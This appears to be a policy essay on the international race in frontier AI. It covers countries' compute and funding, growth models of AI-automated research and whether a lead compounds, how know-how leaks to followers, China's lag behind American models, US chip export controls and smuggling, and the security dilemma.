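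The project was smaller than its number of parameters suggests. Running 4,000 chips for 60 days takes about 5.8 million chip-hours, which would cost less than $30 million even at $5 an hour. At full speed, the chips could have done between 5 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations in that time, depending on the number format. But training runs reach only a fraction of full speed, which Denain and Wu assume is 15 to 35 per cent for most of the work. That gives roughly 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the threshold of 10²⁶ that Schwab and colleagues use for frontier developers. The chips were equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, less than 1 per cent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

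A shortage of compute, and of the capital to buy it, limits frontier AI research in France. The country had the researchers, since Mistral's founders came from DeepMind and Meta's Paris laboratory. It also has enough electricity to export more than any other European country.

Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, was Germany's best-known attempt at frontier AI. In November 2023 it announced more than $500 million in funding, with the public support of the economy minister, Robert Habeck. But much of that was research grants and promised orders, and Microsoft had committed a reported $10 billion to OpenAI earlier that year. In 2024 Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build large general-purpose models and turned to software that helps companies and public bodies use AI, including other developers' models. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that a European language model wasn't enough to make a business.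 Germany has plenty of researchers and industrial customers, so the main obstacle was a lack of investors willing to fund years of losses. A bigger investor might have kept the company building large models for longer, though probably not at the frontier.

The Emirates have money, energy, land and a government that wants AI badly. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a state-funded laboratory in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, then one of the strongest open-weight models, which it had trained on 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon. Since that autumn, American rules have required permission for sales of the best chips to the Emirates, however much the country can spend. Access to chips has been its clearest barrier since then. The country also recruits many of its researchers abroad, and a lack of experienced people may well hold it back once the chips arrive.

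### Is the obstacle political will?

Many European founders and politicians blame regulation or timid governments for Europe's position. They are partly right about data centres, which Dutch politicians chose to restrict. Europe 2031 estimates that an ambitious policy could raise Europe's share of world AI compute from about 5 per cent to 15 per cent by 2031, while present policy would leave it slightly above 5 per cent. These figures are scenario assumptions rather than a tested forecast, but they imply that policy matters a great deal. But part of the increase would come from American companies building in Europe, which would add data centres without giving Europe a frontier developer.

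Regulation explains less. The EU's AI Act doesn't bind Britain or Japan, and Japan's 2025 AI law mainly promotes the technology and sets no fines. Neither country has produced an independent frontier developer. China makes companies register generative AI services before offering them to the public, yet it is in second place. Britain did produce DeepMind, which still has its headquarters in London, but the founders sold it to Google in 2014. The sale gave them money and computers on a scale no British company was offering.

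Political will can't be the whole explanation either, since the Emirates have had plenty of it. For the Netherlands or South Korea, the sums are too large whatever the government wants. Lack of will is a more plausible explanation for Germany, Japan, Britain and France, which could find 1 to 1.5 per cent of GDP if they treated frontier AI as they treat defence, and for the EU as a whole, which would need only 0.2 per cent. But EU members would have to agree on which company gets the money and which countries host the data centres. Even if Europe had decided in 2026, Europe 2031 forecasts that most of the extra capacity would open only in 2030 or 2031.

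## Does a lead in AI grow by itself?

A lead grows by itself if being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead. In AI, a leader's revenue could buy it more compute, its compute could attract researchers, its users could supply data, and its AI systems could do more of its research. Revenue already buys compute on a very large scale. Using AI to do AI research could matter more than the other three effects combined, but estimates of how strong this effect is are too uncertain to show whether it would make a lead grow.

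### Revenue buys compute

A developer with a better model wins customers, spends the income on chips, and uses the chips to develop the next model. Anthropic's revenue already exceeds its compute bill, but most companies' revenue does not yet. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but that outside investors still fund much of their spending. Investors base their funding on the progress they expect, so a company that seems to be ahead can raise money before it has the customers.

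The strength of this loop depends on how much extra money a given improvement in a model brings in, which nobody has measured. Having money also doesn't always mean that data centres get built. Cunningham and colleagues mention at least 20 American projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

Followers earn revenue too, so the leader widens its relative lead only if its compute grows by a larger percentage than theirs. The American share of new compute has been rising, but American export controls restrict Chinese buyers, so the lead in compute isn't growing entirely by itself.

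### Researchers follow compute

Researchers tend to join the AI developers where they can run the most experiments. Their work improves the developer's next model, which brings in money for more compute, and the added compute attracts more researchers. Staff numbers at frontier developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

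However, far fewer AI researchers move to the United States now than in 2017, although the American lead in compute has been growing, so compute evidently isn't the only thing that decides where researchers live. Human researchers may also become less important. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, one frontier developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ.

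### Users supply data and experience

When people use a model, its developer can record what they ask for, which answers they reject, and whether the code it wrote worked. The developer can train the next model on that record, and the better model should attract more users. The case for this loop is still mostly theoretical. Cunningham and colleagues include it in their model, but they found hardly any estimates of what AI companies spend on data. Business customers also often forbid developers to train on their data.

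Developers need less user data in mathematics and coding, because a model can generate its own attempts at a problem and a computer can check which ones succeed. Chan and colleagues expect fields such as biology to rely more on slow and costly feedback from the real world, so experience from use may matter more there. AI companies also have data on how their own staff use AI to build AI, which should help them automate that work before others do.

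### How much AI research does AI do?

In January 2025, AI systems wrote a few per cent of the code that Anthropic approved for use, and by May 2026 they wrote over 80 per cent. The share of research and development work that they completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, take these figures from Anthropic's own reports. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months.

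AI systems are also getting better at deciding what to do next in research. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced staff can finish in hours or days.

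It's much harder to tell how much all this speeds up research. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, a figure that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. A 2026 survey of technical workers by the evaluation group METR gave a range of 1.4 to 2 times. Such self-reports can be badly wrong. In a METR trial with the weaker tools of early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

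### The growth equation

Economists often describe research with an equation from a 1995 paper by Charles Jones:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · L^λ

A is the stock of know-how, and dA/dt is how fast it grows. L is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent φ describes how existing know-how affects new discoveries. If φ is above 0, past discoveries help researchers make new ones. If φ is below 0, each new discovery takes more work because researchers have already made the easy ones. With φ below 1 and a fixed number of researchers, know-how grows by a smaller percentage every year.

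The exponent λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much extra researchers speed up discovery. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up discovery by only about 41 per cent, because some of them duplicate each other's work.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works out what changes when AI does the research. Suppose that A measures how much research an AI system can do with one unit of compute, and that C is the amount of compute. Research effort is then L = A × C, and the equation becomes:

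dA/dt = θ · C^λ · A^(φ+λ)

Know-how still affects how hard the next discovery is, but it now also makes the AI workforce larger, so the combined exponent is p = φ + λ.

If two countries have equal compute and p is above 1, the leader's know-how grows by a larger percentage than the follower's, so the ratio between them rises. If p is below 1, the leader's know-how grows by a smaller percentage and the ratio falls. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. The follower starts with know-how of 1 and the leader with 2, and each country's know-how, A, grows as dA/dt = A^p.

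| p | Periods passed | Follower | Leader | Ratio | Follower's lag in periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | – |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 1.5 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 14.8 | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 4.0 | 23.3 | 5.8 | 0.59 |

When p is 0.5, the absolute gap still grows, from 1 to 1.8, but the ratio falls. When p is 1.5, the leader's know-how would become infinite after about 1.4 periods, so the equation can describe real growth only for a limited time.

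For any given p, a follower with the same compute as the leader reaches each level a fixed time later. But when progress speeds up, a follower with the same lag needs more compute to match the leader. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, a rate that Cunningham and colleagues use in their calculations. A developer six months behind then needs 1.7 times the leader's compute to match it. If progress became ten times as fast for both, a developer still six months behind would need 243 times the leader's compute.

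A country with more compute can stay ahead even if p is below 1, and the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China. If φ = 0 and λ = 0.5, then p is 0.5. With a sevenfold compute advantage, the ratio of the leader's know-how to the follower's then approaches 7, whether the leader starts far ahead or level.

Revenue can also raise the exponent. If doubling a country's know-how brought in enough money to double its compute, C would grow in step with A and add another λ, raising p from 0.5 to 1 in this example. Two loops that are each too weak to sustain steady growth alone can therefore produce steady or accelerating growth together. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines technological and economic loops in a fuller model. In its simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of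 the work in other research sectors produces infinite growth within six years.

### Is p above 1?

Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/(1 − φ) rather than p itself. The ratio is the number of times know-how doubles for each doubling of research effort. If φ is below 1, the ratio is above 1 exactly when p is.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) cites an estimate of 1.2 for this ratio in AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if the ratio stayed that high after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

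Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates 1.07, with a 95 per cent range from 0.45 to 2.52. He adds a second condition: AI must take over new kinds of research task fast enough. Otherwise the project would have plenty of AI labour for the automated tasks but would still have to wait for humans to do the rest. His estimate for this condition is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, though its range starts at 0.60. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of his simulations. The biggest uncertainty was how fast AI research is becoming more efficient. Existing estimates of this rate differ by about a factor of ten.

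Cunningham and colleagues test whether the loop is already strong enough to make progress accelerate without more people or compute. They calculate that for that, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale, would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. If Anthropic's staff became four times as productive over that time, each point added about 9 per cent. The loop was therefore too weak even on this generous assumption, although Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger, and their calculation leaves out newer models.

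The loop could weaken after AI takes over the research, partly because AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. According to Chan and colleagues, limited data suggest that better software alone can't keep progress accelerating if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They don't know whether experiments have to grow that much. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that the standard equation overestimates what a huge workforce can do, because it assumes that λ stays the same however many researchers there are. A project may not have enough separate, useful tasks for millions of them. The author still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion.

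Ord points out that each round of improvement takes time, and a large training run can last three months or more. If rounds can't be shortened below some limit, growth can't become infinite in a finite time. He considers it plausible that growth would speed up for a while, continue at a fast but constant percentage, and then flatten out near some limit. If two countries had equal compute, the ratio between the leader and the follower would grow during the speed-up, hold steady, and shrink once the leader slowed down. Ord also warns that measurements over a short period can't confirm or rule out an explosion, because the result depends on what happens later.

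The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that forecasts of self-improving AI quickly becoming far more intelligent than people depend on growth assumptions with too little support. A digest of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, titled *Summary*, lists among his reasons that the claim that such growth will be prolonged is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, and that ideas get harder to find, as they have in drug and agricultural research. *Rebooting the Singularity* replies to philosophical critics of the hypothesis and argues that people should take it more seriously than many now do.

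φ already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so that difficulty alone doesn't settle whether a lead grows by itself. With φ = 0.4 and λ = 0.7, a fixed human workforce would make smaller percentage gains every year, yet p would be 1.1 once AI did the research. Thorstad's point about the burden of proof is stronger. Estimates range from below 0.5 to above 2.5, which is compatible with a lead that shrinks and with one that grows very fast. That range is a reason to take a self-growing lead seriously, but not to treat it as an established fact.

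### Could one country outgrow all the others?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to whole economies. Once AI and robots can do nearly all work, a country can turn its output into more labour by building more of them. The extra labour produces more output, so growth gets faster as the economy gets bigger. If every country follows the same path without trading, the biggest economy's share of world output rises to over 99 per cent. Forethought describes the argument as speculative and notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

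Trade makes this harder, because countries that trade with each other grow like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To prevent this, a country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks the United States might reach that share through its lead in AI, since Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's grew eightfold, the American share would rise to about 73 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

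No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Forethought considers a case in which every country's output falls to a third of its previous level, which would leave the leader's share of world output unchanged. It argues that a leader might accept such a loss if its economy could soon double every year. But the losses would probably be unequal. The United States relies on foreign companies for several steps in making AI chips, the most important industry for a lead in AI, so it could lose more there than some of its rivals.

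A bloc might also hesitate because some of its members could later outgrow the others. Forethought doesn't find this very convincing, since a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and a national government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away. It takes copying by followers much more seriously. It concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest only with a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, expects leaks to fall sharply once AI systems do the research, because few people would know the secrets.

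An economic lead could still be temporary, since followers would catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. Forethought suggests that the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space first. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would have far more energy than all the others combined.

### Which countries and companies would benefit?

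Whether a lead in AI grows by itself depends on how much of the chip supply chain AI can speed up. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three versions of the feedback loop. They give very rough odds that progress would accelerate in each, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation and war.

| What AI improves | Main delay in each round | Odds of acceleration | Countries most likely to take part |
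|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months, to train a new model | about 50% | United States |
| Software and chip technology | Many months, to make new chips | about 75% | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Netherlands |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | Years, to build factories | about 90% | All of these, plus China, the Gulf states and many others |

Of the three loops, the software loop would concentrate power the most but is the least likely to accelerate. If progress depends on better chips, the leader needs the Netherlands and Taiwan. If it depends on building factories quickly, China's industrial base becomes a major advantage.

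Revenue and data from users mainly help the company that receives them, so a country doesn't get a better AI developer when its people use foreign products. The United Arab Emirates has the highest rate of AI use in the world, but much of the revenue and experience from that use presumably goes to American companies. A company's home country benefits if the company builds data centres and pays taxes there, though it may do some of both abroad.

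A concentration of researchers helps a country more than it helps any single company. When a researcher leaves OpenAI for Anthropic, OpenAI loses that person's experience but the United States keeps it.

AI that does AI research first helps the company that built it, because its staff can use a new model before anyone outside can. But a country with several developers may benefit from this feedback loop even when the loop within each company is weak. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a theoretical model to show that sharing improvements can make progress self-amplifying across a group of organisations when no single member could achieve this alone. American companies compete and keep secrets, but they also hire each other's staff, which can spread improvements between them. The effect could also cross borders if foreign developers learn of the improvements.

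Forethought also considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world, and finds it unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, and then more than half of the world's machines, buildings and other physical capital before rivals caught up. If it started with $1 trillion of capital that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion that Forethought estimates for the rest of the world. But Forethought expects the capital to double about once a year at first, so the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months. Its government would also have strong security reasons to step in.

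## What lets other countries catch up?

Copying an advance usually costs less than making it, so a country's lead in AI shrinks unless it keeps making new advances. Know-how spreads to other countries through scientific papers, models that anyone can download, chatbots' answers, stolen files and researchers who change jobs. Most of these channels can bring a follower close to the leader, but not level with it. To catch up fully, a country also needs plenty of chips and good researchers of its own, and the United States has spent four years trying to keep the best chips out of China.

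### How know-how leaks

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, and anyone could build on it. The largest American developers now publish much less, but even an announcement helps rivals by showing that a method works. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, but it did not explain how it had trained them. Four months later DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its method, so American developers could learn from it.

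An open-weight release gives other countries a finished model for the price of running it. They can adapt it to their own language or industry, but they don't get the training data or the record of failed experiments, which they would need to make the next model.

In its R1 paper, DeepSeek tested distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, and the model then solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a hard American mathematics competition. A model of the same size solved only 47 per cent when DeepSeek instead gave it the trial-and-error training that had produced R1. Distillation therefore worked much better than repeating that training on a smaller model, but the distilled model still scored below R1, which solved 79.8 per cent. In February 2026 Anthropic accused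 DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

A country could reach the frontier in a day by stealing the weights of the leader's best model, if it had the chips to run it. It would fall behind again when the leader released its next model. Stolen designs and training code would stay useful for longer. In January 2026, an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was building a business in China.

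Researchers who change employers can tell the new one which experiments failed, and unlike a copied model, they keep making discoveries. In 2025, ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui from Google and Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI. If a country has enough chips, researchers like them can help it reach the frontier.

Finally, reaching any given capability takes less computation over time. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. DeepSeek V3 took about a sixth of that, and its March 2025 version scores eleven points higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But the leader can use more efficient methods too, and put the computation it saves into building more capable models.

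### An equation for catching up

A simple equation can illustrate how leaks limit a lead. The numbers here are invented. Let x be the natural logarithm of the leader's advantage, so that x is 0 when two countries are level and 0.69 when the leader has twice the follower's know-how. Then:

dx/dt = g_L − g_F − δx

The leader's own research increases its know-how at rate g_L, and the follower's own research increases its know-how at rate g_F. Know-how also leaks from the leader to the follower, at a speed set by δ. The leak term grows with the gap x between them, because a follower that is further behind has more left to copy.

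The gap stops changing when x = (g_L − g_F)/δ. If g_L = 1.1, g_F = 0.6 and δ = 1 per year, the gap settles at 0.5, so the leader has about 1.65 times the follower's know-how. Since the leader's know-how grows at 1.1 a year, the follower reaches the leader's present level after 0.5/1.1 years, or about five and a half months.

| Case | g_L | g_F | δ | Gap settles at | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
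| Starting case | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Leader keeps its secrets better | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 10.9 |
| Follower has fewer chips | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.8 | 8.7 |
| Follower's own research keeps pace | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

As long as the leader's growth rate, g_L, is larger than the follower's, g_F, no amount of leakage closes the gap. Papers, downloads and distillation mostly raise the leakage rate, δ, so they hold a follower at a fixed distance. Experienced researchers and extra chips raise g_F, whether a country buys, rents or smuggles the chips.

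The equation treats the growth rates as constant, but a lead might speed up the leader's research. Suppose that g_L − g_F equals a + bx, where a and b are positive. If b is smaller than δ, the gap settles at a/(δ − b). If b is larger, the gap grows without limit. Whether AI that does AI research lets one country pull away therefore depends partly on how fast that country's discoveries leak out. Nobody has good measurements of either b or δ.

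### How far behind are Chinese and open-weight models?

Analysts can measure how far a Chinese model lags by finding when an American model first reached the same score. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same score at the end of March 2025, so the lag was eight months. DeepSeek's score has an error margin of about three points either way, which equals two or three months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year.

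From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones on this index by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, got a similar figure from its own tests, which put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in the spring of 2026. Epoch AI's close estimate is a useful check on CAISI's, since the Commerce Department also runs the export controls and Epoch AI has no such role.

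DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro only about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and two of the nine were not public, so a developer couldn't easily have trained for them. CAISI also rated GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, lower than its developer did. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, while CAISI's software test put it well below the older Opus 4.6.

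Caixin Global (2026) reports that the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models was only 2.7 per cent in Stanford HAI's 2026 survey. This figure compares scores and doesn't measure how many months a government would have to wait for a Chinese model as good as today's American ones.

According to *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, up from three months in an October 2025 estimate. The average gap was eight points, which would take about seven months at 14 points a year. The four- and seven-month figures differ partly because scores rise in jumps as new models are released. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 recommends fitting a smooth line to each country's models and comparing the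 lines, which is roughly what CAISI does. CAISI's tests don't support the idea that China's lag shrank in 2026, although the four-month figure may mean that it did, since many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, added to the disagreement over how far Chinese models trail American ones. Analysts quoted in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) thought it could narrow the gap to weeks. A few days later, American and British government testers reported that it scored 32.2 per cent for cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). CAISI, the American testing body, acknowledges that this estimate relied on a single test with 41 tasks, so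 it is weak evidence about Kimi K3's general ability.

All these comparisons cover released models. If American developers hold back stronger models for longer than Chinese developers do, the true lag is larger.

### Why the lag is short when the compute gap is large

The United States has roughly seven times China's compute, but better methods and more chips could let China make up that difference in less than a year. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, and China's stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, the recent world rate, then what China can do with its chips grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, China would make up a factor of seven in ten months. Leaks could easily shorten that to seven or eight months. If China's stock of chips only doubled each year, the lag would be 13 months without leaks.

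How well developers use their compute matters too. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI's Grok 3 took about 80 times as many operations to train as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out nine months later and scored six points higher.

Some tests also hide the gap because the best models have nearly full marks. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 show how much the choice of test matters:

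| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100% | 97% |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

No test measures how many copies of a model a country can run. With a seventh of the chips, China can serve fewer users and use fewer AI systems for research, even if its best model is nearly as good.

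### How China reached second place

China built its position largely on foreign chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90 per cent were trained on Western hardware. In 2024 roughly a million Nvidia chips reached China legally, most of them versions that Nvidia had slowed to meet American rules, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips.

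China had access to the same published papers and downloadable models as Germany and Japan, but it also had big cloud companies to pay for research and many developers learning from each other's open-weight releases. After testing Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, CAISI noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the open-weight frontier. Another country could follow this route, but it would need chips and money as well as the papers.

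### What the export controls deny China

In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of AI chips that matched or outperformed Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020. A year later it tightened the rules to cover chips that Nvidia had redesigned to avoid them. The United States and its allies also deny China the most advanced chipmaking machines, and American rules bar TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies. Since December 2024 American rules have also covered high-bandwidth memory.

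The United States has both tightened and loosened its controls on chip sales to China. In April 2025 Washington required licences for the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had made for China, and relented in July. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is over six times as powerful as the H20. The chips would pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), by the American think tank IFP, estimates that the rule allowed up to a million chips, four times what China could make itself in 2026. Epoch AI's newer estimate of Huawei's output that year is much higher, and a million H200s would only slightly exceed it.

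Few of these chips arrived. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the controls, pressed his staff to approve sales faster. But in July 2026 he told Congress that exports had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Beijing was holding them up, and in August it let in the first H200s case by case. Most of each company's allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

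Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of these older-generation chips in its third quarter and said in November that it had stopped shipping them (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). At the reported price of $27,000 each, those sales would be about 90,000 chips, less than a tenth of what the rule allowed.

Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries until Washington restricted that too. On 15 November, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control agency, announced a rule requiring a licence for chips going to data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold given in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) works out at only about 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil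 and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. Controls meant for China now also affect several states that only host data centres.

### How chips get through anyway

Smugglers often buy chips through a company in a third country. Selling the chips inside China is legal, so dealers there can advertise openly. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company, much of it to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up such allegations to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Courts haven't yet ruled on most of these cases, and some chips may never have reached China. But investigators and journalists presumably miss a lot of smuggling. Epoch AI assumes they find about a quarter of it but allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent, which is the main reason its estimate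 of total smuggling has such a wide range.

Chinese companies also got around the controls on parts. Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through a shell company in 2024. Chinese firms also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in the months before the ban on that memory took effect.

### Huawei's roadmap

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would together match the performance of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia's own output for the year should match about 23 million. Memory is the main bottleneck. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips will use high-bandwidth memory made in China, and the rest will use slower memory, previously stockpiled memory or smuggled parts.

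Huawei plans a new Ascend chip every year. This year's model, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. The Ascend 970, planned for late 2028, should be the first to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes the processors, can't get the machines needed to make finer circuits, so Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits instead. That technique won't reach its AI chips until 2030, about two years after Nvidia is due to do something similar with finer circuits.

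Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by wiring more of them together, up to 8,192 in a system due at the end of 2026. How well this works depends on software, and Huawei's is years behind Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but the two companies couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

### Do the controls protect the lead or build a rival?

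The case for the controls is that compute is the one part of AI where the United States is clearly ahead. McGuire calculates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 and will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Even if Huawei made four million chips that year, they would provide about 2 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's. But selling China three million H200s in 2026 would have given it more compute than it could make in a year until at least 2028. Sales can also leave American buyers with fewer chips, since factories have no spare capacity. IFP estimates that making 100,000 H200s could delay 75,000 of the more powerful B200s.

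Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang has argued for years that giving up the Chinese market harms the United States. Nvidia had about 90 per cent of that market before the export controls and about half by May 2025. Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia chips have to make Huawei's work, and the faults they find help Huawei improve its software and its next designs. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is also expanding fast. Epoch AI uses estimates that CXMT's monthly production of wafers for high-bandwidth memory will grow from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. American companies also lose income they could spend on research. The investment bank Jefferies expects the November rule to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

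These arguments are partly about different periods. The evidence for the years up to 2030 supports the case for the controls. Epoch AI calculates that even if Chinese memory production grew 18-fold, Huawei's output in 2030 would be at most 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. After 2030, China may have a supply chain that no foreign government can cut off. The controls will have contributed to this, but they are not the only cause, since Beijing had already named hardware as a weakness in its 2017 AI plan.

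Lifting the controls now would probably not win the market back. China went on refusing most deliveries after Washington offered the more powerful H200, which casts doubt on McGuire's view in late 2025 that it was refusing weaker American chips as a negotiating tactic. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, explains the refusals as an effort to keep up demand for Chinese chips, which fits what has happened since.

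The controls have not clearly increased China's lag in released models, which averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025 and was about eight months in spring 2026. But the lag might have shrunk without them, and smuggled and rented chips have weakened their effect. If the November rule stops most of the renting, Chinese developers will depend more on Huawei just as Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory runs out.

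## Why would one state's AI progress push another to join?

A state can stay eight months behind the leader in AI for years without coming to harm. Whether its government will accept this gap depends on what it thinks the states ahead might do with their advantage. Even a leader with peaceful aims can frighten other states, for reasons political scientists worked out long before anyone built an AI model.

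### The security dilemma

John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in a 1950 article, *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. He described groups living side by side with no authority above them. Each builds up its power because it fears attack or domination. Its neighbours can't be sure that the power is only for protection, so all of the groups can end up arming even if none of them wants a war.

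Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) explains why the dilemma is severe in some periods and mild in others, using two factors. The first is whether attack is easier than defence, which depends on how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar a rival spends on attack. If it needs less than a dollar, two states of similar size can both be safe. The second is whether outsiders can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, as they can with a fortress but not with a tank, which can be used for both.

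The security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and offensive weapons look like defensive ones, because a peaceful state then has to arm in the same way as an aggressor and has good reason to strike early. If other states can tell the two kinds of weapon apart, an offensive build-up at least gives them some warning. If defence is easier, states may still alarm each other, but they can safely wait before responding.

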